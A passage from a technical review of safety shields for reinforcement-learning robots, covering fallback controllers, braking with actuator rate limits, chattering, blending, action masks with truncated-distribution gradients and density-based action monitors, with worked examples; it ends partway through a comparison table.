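The most informative result is for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The robot stayed safe and earned the full 1,000 points for remaining upright, but the shield intervened at every step, so the score came entirely from the backup controller rather than the learned policy. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method can only perform well with a good backup controller and a large enough invariant set.

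### What to do after stopping

Even a successful fallback may leave the robot stuck. A robot that has stopped in front of an obstacle can ask its policy for another action and receive the same unsafe proposal. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, define a ladder of four responses for cases in which the shield rejects every candidate action:

- stop with a braking manoeuvre that the designers verified in advance
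- reverse to the most recent state in which a candidate passed
- generate more varied candidates over a shorter horizon
- ask a human operator to take control.

According to the paper, the robot tries these in order until one succeeds. A verified stop should always succeed, so the other three only make sense for getting a stopped robot moving again. The shield protects the first step by accepting a candidate only if the robot could still brake safely after the part it is about to execute.

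Zhong and colleagues tested the system on simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 episodes per version. The two shielded versions in the middle rows of the table execute admissible candidates without a learned ranking, while the last version ranks the candidates by predicted progress and risk.

| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
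| One-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| Full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Full shield and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The full shield prevented most collisions, but the robot got stuck more often. Ranking the candidates reduced this problem because the robot more often chose a safe action that also made progress. Some collisions still occurred with both versions. Zhong and colleagues limit their guarantee to cases where the robot's model and its map of free space are accurate, and they did not test the system on real robots.

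### A fallback that takes time to begin

A discrete shield can switch directly from "accelerate" to "brake" if its model allows it. A real vehicle's acceleration takes time to change, so a fallback that looks safe in the model can fail on the road.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and accelerating at 1 m/s² when the shield orders full braking. If the brakes responded instantly, the car would stop within 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. But suppose the acceleration can change by at most 4 m/s² per second, a limit of 4 m/s³. Going from +1 to −5 m/s² then takes 6/4 = 1.5 s. At the end of this ramp, the speed is

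10 + 1 × 1.5 − ½ × 4 × 1.5² = 7 m/s,

and the car has covered

10 × 1.5 + ½ × 1 × 1.5² − ⅙ × 4 × 1.5³ ≈ 13.9 m.

Full braking from 7 m/s takes another 4.9 m, for a total of about 18.8 m. If the wall is 14 m away, the car hits it at almost 7 m/s. A shield that simulated instant braking would have classified this state as recoverable, with 4 m to spare.

The remedy is to include the current acceleration in the state and the ramp in the simulation, because distance and speed alone no longer determine whether the car is safe. A car already braking at 1 m/s² needs only about 13.7 m to stop from 10 m/s, so it can stop before a wall 14 m away. The extra variable would greatly enlarge a Hamilton–Jacobi grid, but it adds only one number to the state simulated in model predictive shielding.

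### Chattering

Fallbacks, like predictive filters, can cause chattering, which is rapid switching between the policy's action and the shield's correction. This can happen in the braking car even if the brakes respond instantly. Suppose the learned policy always proposes to coast. At 14 m and 10 m/s, the shield rejects this and brakes fully for half a second. The car is then 9.63 m from the wall at 7.5 m/s, where one step of coasting is safe, so the shield returns control to the policy. After that step, the shield has to brake fully until the car stops. The five commands are −5, 0, −5, −5 and −5 m/s². With the ramp limit of 4 m/s³, the car could not follow these commands, because its acceleration can change by only 2 m/s² per half-second.

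A more accurate model does not necessarily prevent chattering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues observed it in a simulation with a very accurate model.

#### Hysteresis

Hysteresis means using one threshold for taking control and a stricter one for giving it back. For example, the shield might return control to the car's policy only if the proposed action would leave the car at least 3 m more than it needs to stop. The car then brakes continuously and stops 4 m from the wall, while the original shield stopped it 0.25 m away. A 1 m margin would be too small because it would only delay the coasting by one step.

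Hysteresis doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as the backup controller is safe the whole time it has control, but the policy loses control for longer.

#### Longer prediction

The filter by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues considers corrections over several future steps, which greatly reduced their real drone's oscillations. A second measure, of how much the commands change over a flight, was 2.6 without a filter and 30.3 with the standard filter. It fell to 23.2 when the filter considered two steps, 13.7 with five, and 6.2 with ten.

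The ten-step filter intervened earlier and therefore more often, with 194 corrections in 497 time steps instead of 76, but its largest correction was about a third smaller. In simulation, looking ten steps ahead increased the solving time by about 60%. A designer who wants to avoid a few abrupt corrections has to accept frequent small ones, so a higher intervention rate alone does not mean that a shield is worse.

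#### Limits on the rate of change

A shield can also forbid large changes between consecutive actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that this limit needs careful tuning and does not affect smaller oscillations.

The limit must be part of the safety check. If a separate filter smooths the commands after the check, the machine executes an action that the shield has not verified. In the example, smoothing the command from −5 m/s² to −0.5 m/s² would make it unsafe. When the check includes the limit, an action is acceptable only if the machine can reach a safe action from it at every later step without exceeding the limit.

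*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) uses a weaker form of rate limit. The simulated aircraft has a grid of 20 possible commands, which combine five angles of attack with four throttle settings. The shield first finds the safe commands, meaning those that keep the aircraft within its limits. It then searches outward from the previous command, one grid step at a time, and allows only the closest safe commands. If none are within a set distance, it allows every safe command.

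This rule makes large changes less common while keeping the aircraft safe in the model. But it can't rule them out, because the safe commands are computed as if the aircraft could switch to any command immediately. The evidence is also limited to a simulated recovery, with no run without the rule for comparison.

For continuous actions, the corresponding local set is the part of the safe action set that can be reached from the previous action. If the braking car's last acceleration was −1 m/s², it can reach values between −3 and +1 m/s² within half a second. If the only safe values were below −3, the shield should have intervened earlier. To guarantee that a safe value is always within reach, the designer must include the previous action in the state when computing the control invariant set.

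### Blending the policy with the fallback

A shield can also mix the policy's action with the fallback and increase the fallback's share as danger approaches. This is possible with real-valued actions but not with a finite list of commands. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) gives the example of "up" and "right", which can't be averaged into another command. Its method blends the probabilities of the two commands instead.

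Averaging real-valued actions can be dangerous. In the steering example, −10° and +10° are both safe because they pass the obstacle on opposite sides, but their average, 0°, leads straight into it. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) notes that blending can cause such collisions even in simple, static scenes, and that they can be hard to predict. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes the same problem when a human and an automatic controller share control of a robot arm.

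The cause is that the safe action set is not convex. When the set is convex, every weighted average of two safe actions is also safe. Convexity also helps when the policy proposes an unsafe action. For the car at 14 m, a mix of +1 m/s² from the policy and −5 m/s² from the fallback is safe if the policy's share is at most about 68%. The shield only has to find this limit along the line between the two actions, however many action variables there are.

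#### Blending according to the remaining margin

Another method can make blending safe without a convex safe action set. It gives the backup controller more control as the system nears the limit beyond which it cannot recover, and full control at that limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies this method to the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet, continuously blending the commands of a human or AI pilot with those of a backup controller.

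The car shows why this works. Let h again be the car's spare stopping distance. The policy always proposes to coast and has full control while h is at least 8 m. Below that, its share is h/8, so the command is

a = −5 × (1 − h/8).

Full braking leaves h unchanged, while coasting reduces it at the speed v. The blend therefore reduces h at the rate vh/8, so h never becomes negative, as with a control barrier function. Starting 18 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the car brakes gradually harder, reaching a deceleration of about 4.4 m/s², and stops about 1 m from the wall.

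Braking that varies continuously can still change too quickly for the hardware. In this example, the acceleration initially changes at 6.25 m/s³, above the limit of 4 m/s³. If the blending starts at h = 12.5 m instead of 8 m, the car stays within the limit during braking, but it has to start braking 22.5 m from the wall and stops about 2.5 m away from it.

The proof assumes that the controller acts at every instant, as with a control barrier function, so a digital controller needs an extra margin. This is also why the proof does not conflict with the steering example. Steering at 0° for a moment may be harmless if the backup can still turn the vehicle in time, but holding 0° for a whole time step may be unsafe.

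*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) also describes a provably safe blend and compares it with a quadratic program that uses the same backup controller. Near the boundary, the blend is not optimal because it can only trade the policy's goal against maximum braking. The quadratic program can return other actions, such as turning away while keeping more speed. Blending is simpler to compute, but it may slow the system more than necessary.

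The backup may also consist of two controllers, one that brings the system into the invariant set and another that keeps it there. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) enlarges the set that the backup has to reach, and smooths the switch between two such controllers by interpolating at the boundary of the original set.

When a person is driving, smoothness also affects whether they still feel in control. *Safety with Agency* (2025) studied this in a driving simulator with 83 participants. It compared driving without a filter, driving with a smooth filter that takes the driver's input into account, and driving with a filter that intervenes only at the safety boundary and ignores the driver's input when it does. Both filters used the same safety monitor, so differences between them could be attributed to how they intervened rather than how they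 detected danger.

### Why some jumps cannot be removed

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a controller's policy cannot always be continuous in tasks where a system must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. A policy is continuous if a small enough change in the state causes only a small change in the action.

Suppose the possible starting states form a ring around an obstacle, and the goal is a single region without holes on one side of it. Under a continuous policy, starts that are close together lead to positions that are close together at any later time, so the ring may stretch and bend but remains a closed loop. The policy cannot bring the whole loop into the goal region without some part of it crossing the obstacle, just as you cannot move a rubber band from around a tall post to one side without lifting it over the top or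 cutting it. Every continuous policy must therefore fail from at least one start.

This result depends on requiring the system to reach a goal. If the system can stand still instead, a continuous policy may be able to avoid the obstacle from every start, so the result doesn't show that continuous obstacle avoidance is always impossible. A continuous policy may also succeed if all starts are on one side of the obstacle, by sending every vehicle around the same way. Some vehicles then take a long detour, and those too close to the obstacle may not have enough room.

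In a simulated task of driving around an obstacle, Zou and colleagues found that policies trained to be continuous steered left from the left side of the road and right from the right side. Near the centre they steered almost straight ahead and hit the obstacle. The dangerous range of starting positions was less than a centimetre wide, so these policies had looked safe in tests from random positions. A real robot using a continuous policy and moving at 0.3 m/s also hit the obstacle when it started from a central position.

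The alternative policy produces several candidate actions with weights and uses the one with the highest weight. When a different candidate gets the highest weight, the action can jump from left to right. This policy avoided the obstacle in the simulation and on the robot.

A shield that computes its correction as a continuous function of the state has the same limitation if it must also let the system reach its goal. But a correction that jumps between neighbouring states need not jump over time. A car 1 cm left of the centre can steer smoothly to the left, and a car 1 cm right of it can steer smoothly to the right. Sensor noise could make one car alternate between the two sides. To prevent this, the shield can keep to its chosen side, as with projection, and switch only if that side is no longer recoverable and the other is. It must choose early enough for the steering to respond, so the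 simulated recovery on each side must include the steering's rate limit.

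## Restricting the policy to safe actions

Projection and fallbacks correct an action after the policy has chosen it, whereas an action mask limits the choice in advance. With real-valued actions, the mask rescales the policy by an integral instead of a sum:

π_safe(a | s) = π(a | s) / Z(s) if a is safe, and 0 otherwise.

Here Z(s) is the integral of the policy's density over the safe action set, which is the probability that the unmasked policy would propose a safe action. The result is called a truncated distribution.

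For the braking car with a standard normal policy, Z is 0.18, as calculated earlier. With several independent action variables and a box-shaped safe set, Z is the product of one such number per variable. But in the power-budget example, where a₁ + a₂ may be at most 1, the limit on each motor depends on the other, so Z can't be calculated as a product in this way.

For an irregular set, the shield has to approximate the integral. A grid with 20 points per variable needs 400 evaluations for two variables and 64 million for six. The shield can instead draw random actions from the policy and estimate the integral from the fraction that are safe. But if Z is 0.001, a thousand draws contain one safe action on average, and often none.

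### Why learning needs the integral

If the policy is already trained, a shield can sample actions from it until one is safe, without computing Z, the probability that the policy assigns to safe actions. Training the restricted policy also requires calculating how Z changes with the policy's parameters.

Policy gradient algorithms make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. To do so, they use the derivative of the logarithm of its probability density with respect to the network's parameters. For a masked policy, this is

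derivative of log π_safe = derivative of log π − derivative of log Z.

The second term matters because changing the policy's mean moves probability into or out of the safe set.

Suppose the braking car executes an acceleration of −1.2 m/s² and earns more reward than expected. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the derivative of log π with respect to the mean is the action, −1.2. The derivative of log Z is the average safe action, about −1.45. Subtracting the second from the first gives the correct gradient, −1.2 − (−1.45) = +0.25, so the algorithm should raise the mean. If it ignores the integral Z, it gets −1.2 and lowers the mean.

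Raising the mean is correct even though −1.2 is below 0, because the mask removes every action above −0.91, and −1.2 is higher than the average of those that remain. The table shows the effect of a small change in the mean.

| Mean of the policy | Density at −1.2 before masking | Z | Density at −1.2 after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.218 | 0.210 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 0.194 | 0.182 | 1.07 |
| +0.1 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 1.09 |

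Lowering the mean raises the density at −1.2 before masking, but the integral Z grows faster, so the masked policy chooses −1.2 less often. About 60% of the masked policy's actions lie between −1.45 and −0.91, where a gradient that ignores Z has the wrong sign.

These errors can cancel out. Most policy gradient algorithms multiply the derivative by the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The missing term is the same for every action in a state, so if the advantages average exactly zero, its effect averages out over many samples. In practice, a neural network estimates the advantages, and if its estimates for a state are too high or too low on average, they push the mean in the wrong direction.

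The cancellation also fails when an algorithm reuses its data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, performs several updates on each batch and limits how much the ratio of an action's new to old density can affect them. If the car's mean moves from 0 to −0.1, the true ratio for the action −1.2 is 0.97. Without the integral, PPO calculates 1.12 and so treats the decrease in density as an increase.

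Learning algorithms may also need the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its actions. Soft actor-critic (SAC), for example, adds entropy to the reward to encourage exploration. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 has an entropy of 1.42 whatever its mean. After masking, the car's policy has an entropy of 0.37 with a mean of 0, but 1.27 with a mean of −3, where most of its probability was already on safe actions. An algorithm that uses the unmasked entropy would use 1.42 in both cases.

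### What each correction does to the distribution

About 82% of the unmasked policy's proposals are unsafe in the braking example. The methods differ in where they put this probability.

| Correction | Where the unsafe 82% goes | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Evenly over the safe interval | −2.68 |
| Fallback to full braking | All at −5 | −4.35 |
| Projection | All at about −0.91 | −1.01 |
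| Truncation | Over the safe interval, in proportion to the policy's density | −1.45 |

Random replacement makes the policy explore more, because it replaces every unsafe proposal with an action drawn uniformly from the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues note that this also makes it harder for the policy to exploit what it has learned. Using a fallback concentrates probability at the fallback action, while projection concentrates it at the boundary of the safe set. Of these methods, only truncation keeps the relative likelihood of the safe actions unchanged.

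After projection, the policy no longer has an ordinary density, because it chooses a single value, about −0.91, with probability 0.82. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, studied the simplest case, in which software clips each command to fixed limits. They describe the result as a mixture of a point mass at each limit and a truncated distribution between them. This mixture can have several peaks even if the original distribution has only one, whereas truncating a single-peaked distribution never adds a peak.

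They also derived a gradient estimate for clipped actions that has the same average as the usual one but less random variation. When a proposal is clipped, the estimate uses the logarithm of the total probability beyond the limit instead of the proposal's log density. For the car, every proposal above −0.91 then contributes a derivative of about +0.32 with respect to the mean. The usual method would use −0.5 for a proposal of −0.5 and +1.5 for a proposal of +1.5, although the car executes the same action in both cases.

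This works for several variables if the policy chooses them independently and each has its own limits. If the safe set is more complicated, projection spreads the probability of unsafe actions over flat faces, edges and corners, and computing the total probability at each place requires further integrals. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls it action aliasing when many unsafe actions are projected to the same safe action and earn the same reward.

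### Squeezing the action range into the safe set

Some masks avoid both the point masses and the integral by shrinking the whole action range until it fits inside the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues' first continuous mask does this separately for each variable:

safe action = (a − a_min) × (width of safe range / width of full range) + lowest safe value.

The car's full acceleration range, −5 to +2.5 m/s², is 7.5 m/s² wide, and its safe range is about 4.09 m/s² wide. A proposal to coast, at 0 m/s², therefore becomes 5 × 4.09 / 7.5 − 5 ≈ −2.27 m/s².

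Krasowski and colleagues require the full range and the safe range to be boxes with the same centre. The formula also works for the car, where the centres differ, but the safe set still has to be a box, which is a serious limitation when safety depends on a combination of variables. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) tried to find box-shaped safe sets for a drone with two coupled thrusts, but the calculation often had no solution. They developed three masks for more general convex sets.

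#### The ray mask

The ray mask moves each proposal along a straight line towards the centre of the safe set. It works in four steps:

- find the centre c of the safe set
- draw a ray from c through the proposed action a
- measure the distance from c to the edge of the safe set along this ray, and to the edge of the full action range
- divide the first distance by the second, and multiply a − c by the result.

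The executed action is c plus this scaled difference. This maps a proposal at the edge of the full range to the edge of the safe set and leaves a proposal at the centre unchanged.

The centre of the car's safe set is about −2.95 m/s². Above the centre, the edge of the safe set is 2.05 m/s² away and the edge of the full action range is 5.45 m/s² away, so a proposal's distance from the centre is multiplied by about 0.375. Coasting (0 m/s²) becomes −2.95 + 0.375 × 2.95 ≈ −1.85 m/s². Below the centre, the two edges coincide, so proposals stay the same.

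The mask maps different proposals to different actions, so the density of the masked action is the density of the original proposal multiplied by a factor that accounts for how much the mask compresses the action space. This factor depends on the safe set and the action but not on the network's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient of the log-density. The usual policy gradient, calculated for the original proposal, is therefore exact and doesn't require estimating an integral.

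The mask changes the policy's entropy by an amount that depends on where the policy puts its probability, so an algorithm that rewards entropy still needs a correction. The designer also has to clip proposals to the full action range before applying the mask, because a normal distribution occasionally produces values outside that range. Without clipping, the formula would turn a proposal of +4 m/s² into about −0.34 m/s², which is unsafe.

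Unlike truncation, the ray mask also changes safe proposals. If the policy proposes braking at 1 m/s², which is safe, the mask changes this to braking at about 2.22 m/s². To brake at 1 m/s², the policy has to propose accelerating at about 2.25 m/s². A policy trained with the mask can learn this relationship, but adding the mask to an already trained policy would change its behaviour even when its actions were already safe.

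#### The generator mask

The generator mask requires the safe set to be a zonotope. The policy chooses factors β, each between −1 and 1, and the shield computes the action c + Gβ, where c is the zonotope's center and G is its generator matrix. Any permitted β gives a safe action, so the shield doesn't need to find the boundary of the safe set.

In the power-budget example, one safe zonotope has centre (0.4, 0.4) and generators (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.2). If the policy outputs β = (1, 0, 0.5), the motors receive 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The output β = (0, 1, 1) gives the same action, so this mask is not one-to-one.

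The density is still easy to calculate if the policy is normal, because a linear transformation of a normal distribution is also normal. If β has mean μ and covariance Σ, the action has mean Gμ + c and covariance GΣGᵀ. Stolz and colleagues derive the exact gradient from this formula. But the formula does not account for the limits on β, so the shield has to clip β first, which makes the formula only approximate when clipping is frequent.

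The policy network needs one output per generator, so the number of generators must be the same in every state. Using more generators can describe the safe set more closely, but the policy then has more outputs to learn.

#### The distributional mask

The distributional mask is the policy's distribution truncated to the safe set. Stolz and colleagues draw actions from it using hit-and-run sampling. Starting from a point in the safe set, the algorithm picks a random direction and finds where the line through the point leaves the set on either side. It then draws a new point on this segment according to the policy's density, which is easy because the problem has only one variable, as in the braking car example.

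One such step stays close to its starting point if the segment is short, so the algorithm takes N³ steps for N action variables, which is 8 steps for two variables, 64 for four and 216 for six. Each step requires two boundary points, so one action with six variables requires 432. If the safe set is a zonotope, finding each boundary point requires solving a small optimisation problem.

The gradient of this mask includes the derivative of log Z. Stolz and colleagues could not compute this derivative for zonotopes, so they treated Z as a constant, which they acknowledge is a substantial simplification.

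### Results on four tasks

Stolz and colleagues compared the masks using PPO, with ten training runs per method and task. In the Seeker task, a point had to reach a goal behind a round obstacle. Two other tasks involved stabilising a simulated drone, with two action variables in one version and four in the other. In all three, the masks allowed only safe actions. On average, these made up 70% of the action space in the Seeker task, 28% in the two-variable drone task and 25% in the four-variable one.

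The fourth task, Walker2D, tested a power limit instead of safety. A simulated two-legged robot had six motor commands, and the squares of these commands could sum to at most 1. This limit is the same in every state and allows only about 8% of all command combinations.

The table shows average returns after training, with standard deviations. Higher returns are better, so the drone scores, which are negative, should be as close to zero as possible. The replacement method swapped each forbidden action for a random permitted one.

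| Method | Seeker | Drone, 2 variables | Drone, 4 variables | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | −71.0 ± 19.7 | −0.80 ± 0.15 | −1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.2 ± 0.1 |
| Replacement | −60.2 ± 20.0 | −0.25 ± 0.03 | −0.68 ± 0.09 | 235 ± 130 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 ± 16.4 | −0.26 ± 0.05 | −0.63 ± 0.03 | 1,942 ± 993 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 ± 22.0 | −0.25 ± 0.02 | −0.68 ± 0.07 | 1,444 ± 703 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 ± 20.0 | −0.23 ± 0.02 | −0.66 ± 0.02 | not tested |

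All three masks did much better than the unmasked policy, but in the drone tasks, random replacement did about as well as the masks. Most of the benefit in those tasks seems to come from executing only safe actions, however the shield selects them. The four-variable drone is also an easy test of how the masks handle the shape of the safe set, because its generators pointed along the action axes, which made its safe sets boxes.

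Masking clearly outperformed replacement in the other two tasks. In the Seeker task, the replacement agents often reached the goal during training but failed when they stopped exploring and always used their preferred action. On Walker2D, the ray mask scored higher than the generator mask, though the difference was smaller than either standard deviation. Stolz and colleagues suspect that the generator mask did worse because it had 36 outputs for six motors, since it beat the ray mask in early tests with 12 outputs.

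The unmasked robot's score of 1.2 on Walker2D is a weak baseline, because any command over the power limit ended the episode. Without this rule, ordinary PPO scored 2,178, but only 0.05% of its commands were within the limit. The ray mask satisfied this strict limit and scored only slightly less.

The distributional mask was too slow to evaluate on Walker2D, where training with it took about 60 hours, about 170 times as long as the baseline's 0.35 hours. Training took about 2.7 times as long as the baseline with the ray mask and 1.6 times as long with the generator mask. A typical shield would slow training with these two masks more, because the set of permitted commands never changed on Walker2D. In the Seeker task, which required a new safe set at every step, training took 19 times as long as the baseline with the ray mask and 16 times as long with the generator mask.

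### Estimating the integral

*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) addresses the distributional mask's two main weaknesses, its missing integral and its slow sampling.

If the safe set is a box and the policy chooses each variable independently from a normal distribution, Z and the entropy have exact formulas. To sample each variable, the shield draws a random number between 0 and 1 and returns the value that has this share of the safe probability below it. For the car, a draw of 0.5 gives −1.33 m/s².

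For other convex sets, the method calculates Z and the entropy as if the safe set were a box. It can use a large box inside the safe set, which makes Z too small, or the smallest box around it, which makes Z too large. It can also combine the two, giving the outer box a weight of 1/2ᵈ for d action variables and the inner box the rest. The approximation affects learning but not safety, because the shield still draws actions from the true safe set.

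For example, if both motors in the power-budget example have standard normal policies and must also receive non-negative power, the safe set is a triangle and Z is about 0.068. The best inner box lets each motor use up to 0.5 and gives an estimate of 0.037. The outer box lets each use up to 1 and gives 0.117. The weighted combination is ¾ × 0.037 + ¼ × 0.117 ≈ 0.057, the closest of the three estimates. In a test on random safe sets, the combination also had the lowest median error for every number of action variables from two to six.

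To speed up sampling, the shield draws actions from the original policy until it finds a safe one, and switches to hit-and-run only if the first 100 are all unsafe. With the car's Z of 0.18, it almost never has to switch, but with a Z of 0.01, it switches in about 37% of decisions. Training can therefore still be slow when very little of the policy's probability is on safe actions.

SAC also needs the derivative of a sampled action with respect to the network's parameters. The method writes the action as the policy's mean plus scaled random noise, and draws the noise from a correspondingly shifted safe set. This gives correct samples, but the derivative is wrong if the software treats the noise as fixed. Raising the car's mean by 0.1 would then appear to raise the average safe action by 0.1, when the actual increase is about 0.02 because the limit at −0.91 doesn't move. The exact sampling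 method for boxes avoids this problem.

#### How much it helped

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff tested PPO and SAC with ten runs each on two- and three-dimensional versions of Seeker with several obstacles, and on the drone with two action variables. In their learning curves for both Seeker tasks, agents that ignored the integral learned little or nothing, and the outer box did best among the box approximations. On the drone with box-shaped safe sets, exact formulas also did much better than ignoring the integral.

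The one exception was on the drone, where PPO with general convex sets did slightly better when the integral was ignored than with any of the approximations. Similarly, in the 2024 results, the distributional mask ignored the integral and still had the highest average score on the two-variable drone. The errors may partly cancel in PPO. Tuning may also play a role, since each mask had its own settings for each task in 2024, while the later experiments used settings chosen for the unmasked algorithms. The evidence therefore supports including the integral, especially with SAC, but doesn't show that learning always fails without it.

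The outer box often led to higher returns than the combined estimate, although its estimates of Z were less accurate, so accuracy does not fully explain the improvement either. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff suggest that the outer box helps by preventing Z from becoming extremely small, since very small values can make the calculations unstable.

After training, designers often want the policy to stop exploring and use its most likely action. For a truncated normal policy, this means projecting the mean onto the closest safe action, with distances measured relative to the standard deviations. With a mean of 0, the car would always brake at about 0.91 m/s², exactly at the limit. A masked policy can therefore need the same safety margin as a projected one.

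### What a mask requires of the safe set

A mask needs a description of a large part of the safe set at every decision. In the 2024 experiments, finding each new safe set for a drone meant solving an optimisation problem for the largest zonotope that kept every possible next state in a control invariant set. If this zonotope is much smaller than the true safe set, the mask may remove actions that the policy needs for the task.

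#### Finding a safe set for a robot arm

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) builds an approximate safe set for robot arms from collision checks. The method draws random joint positions near the current one and tests each in a physics simulator. Wherever it finds a collision, it searches back towards a free position and adds a flat boundary there. It then samples again inside the remaining region, up to 12 times, until a statistical test finds few enough collisions.

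The shield applies a ray mask to this region, with the current joint position as the centre. A proposed movement therefore keeps its direction but may become shorter. If the region reaches only half as far as the arm could move in some direction, the mask halves every movement in that direction. This slows the arm near obstacles but, unlike projection, does not push its movements to the boundary. If the test fails after 12 rounds, the arm moves towards the middle of the region instead.

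Beaudin and colleagues tested the method on two robots with three policies, in simulation and on hardware. They report less than half the performance loss of an existing safeguard. But the guarantee is weaker than that of a verified safe set. With their settings, there is at most a 0.5% chance that more than 2% of the region's volume leads to a collision. A policy that favours the unsafe part could still choose it much more than 2% of the time. The guarantee also requires about 2,100 samples per test with these settings, while the paper lists 1,024.

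#### Separate safe regions

All three masks from 2024 assume a convex safe set whose centre and boundary the shield can compute. The safe set in the steering example is not convex, because the midpoint between its two pieces, 0°, leads to a collision. A ray or generator mask can use only one of the pieces, and the shield has to select which.

Truncation can use both pieces of the safe set. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff propose choosing a piece at random, in proportion to the probability the policy assigns to it, and then sampling within that piece. If the policy's mean is 4° and its standard deviation is 10°, the method chooses the right piece 77% of the time and the left piece 23%. For more complicated shapes, it approximates the safe set with small boxes, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of action variables.

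The printed entropy formula is incorrect for several pieces because it adds their entropies without weighting each one by the probability of choosing that piece. The experiments did not include separate safe regions, so there is no evidence yet of how well a policy learns with them.

Choosing a piece at random can also cause the same jumps as projection. With probabilities of 77% and 23%, two consecutive draws would fall on opposite sides of the obstacle about 35% of the time. As with projection, the shield would have to keep to one side to prevent these jumps, in this case by masking out the other.

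## Judging an action by how likely a trusted policy is to take it

Most of the shields described so far need a model of how the system moves, which is often unavailable for a robot that folds towels or wipes up spills. The designer may instead have a record of good behaviour, such as human demonstrations or the logs of a policy that has worked for a long time without accidents. A monitor can compare each proposed action with this record and reject actions that look too unusual.

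With a finite list of actions, a monitor can allow only those whose probability under the trusted policy meets a threshold. A neural network learns from the record how often a trusted driver chooses each acceleration in each state. Suppose the network assigns these probabilities for the car 14 m from the wall: 0.30 to full braking, 0.55 to moderate braking, 0.14 to coasting and 0.01 to accelerating. A monitor with a threshold of 0.15 then allows only the two braking actions.

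With real-valued accelerations, the monitor has to use a density instead, and a threshold on a density is much harder to interpret.

### Densities depend on the units

A density is a probability per unit of the action, so its value depends on the unit. Suppose a trusted policy's steering angles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of 5°. The highest density is about 0.08 per degree, or about 4.6 per radian, because a radian is 57.3 degrees. A monitor that rejects actions with a density below 0.1 would reject every angle if it worked in degrees, but would accept every angle within 13.8° of straight ahead if it worked in radians.

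Dividing each density by the highest density in the same state cancels the unit, but the result still changes if the actions are rescaled nonlinearly. Suppose a policy chooses motor currents uniformly between 0 and 10 amperes, so 1 ampere and 9 amperes have the same density. If the software describes the same commands by the heat they produce, which is proportional to the square of the current, the density at 1 ampere is nine times as high as at 9 amperes.

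Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this problem remains even if a model captures the density exactly. They conclude that using densities to detect anomalies relies on strong assumptions that are often left implicit.

Unlike a probability density, the probability that the trusted policy steers within 1° of the proposed angle is the same whether angles are measured in degrees or radians. But the designer has to choose the size of that region, here 1° on either side, and for a robot with several joints the monitor has to compute an integral like the one for a continuous mask.

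### The densest action is not a typical one

Suppose a trusted policy's commands to seven joints, after scaling, follow independent standard normal distributions. The density is highest when all seven commands equal their averages. The squared distance from that point averages 7, because it is the sum of seven squared numbers that each average 1. At that distance, which is typical of the policy's actions, the density is e^−3.5, or about 0.03, times its peak.

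Yet the policy almost never gives a command close to the centre. About 90% of its commands are between 1.47 and 3.75 from the centre, and only 0.5% are within 1, compared with 68% for a single joint.

This matters if, for example, a broken camera makes the policy network output the average command for every joint. A density threshold gives this failure the best possible score. A typicality test avoids the problem by accepting an action only if its log density is close to the average for the trusted policy's own actions.

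The test still depends on the learned density. In *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020), almost all true samples passed the typicality test of each of several learned densities, but only about 40% of samples from a learned density were typical of the true distribution. A monitor based on such a model would rarely reject a normal action but could accept many abnormal ones. The usual training objective contributes to this because it strongly penalises a model for giving real data too little density, but it can leave density in regions with no data.

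### Thin data, different states and several good actions

Data become sparse quickly as the number of variables grows. A histogram with ten bins for each of seven joints has 10 million cells, and 10,000 demonstrated commands can fill at most 0.1% of them. Wider neighbourhoods contain more data but are less informative. If the data are spread evenly, a neighbourhood containing 1% of them covers 1% of the range for one joint, but 52% of each joint's range for seven. If the monitor also has to match the arm's 14 state variables, the neighbourhood covers 80% of each variable's range.

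The monitor needs the density of the action given the state, because an action that is common overall may be wrong in a particular situation. Good drivers often coast, for example, but not when they are 14 m from a wall at 10 m/s. In a state unlike any in the data, the network still outputs a density, but no data support it, so a separate check has to establish whether the state is familiar.

Another problem arises when a bad action lies between good ones. Suppose the trusted policy passes an obstacle at about −20° or +20°, equally often, with a standard deviation of 3° on each side. A single normal distribution fitted to these angles has a density of about 0.020 per degree at 0° and 0.012 at 20°, so the monitor would rate the collision course at 0° above both safe routes. A mixture of two normal distributions has a density close to zero at 0°.

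### Which models give a usable density

| Model | How it represents the data | Density of a proposed action | Work per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel estimate | Places a small bump of density on every recorded action | Yes | Grows with the size of the record |
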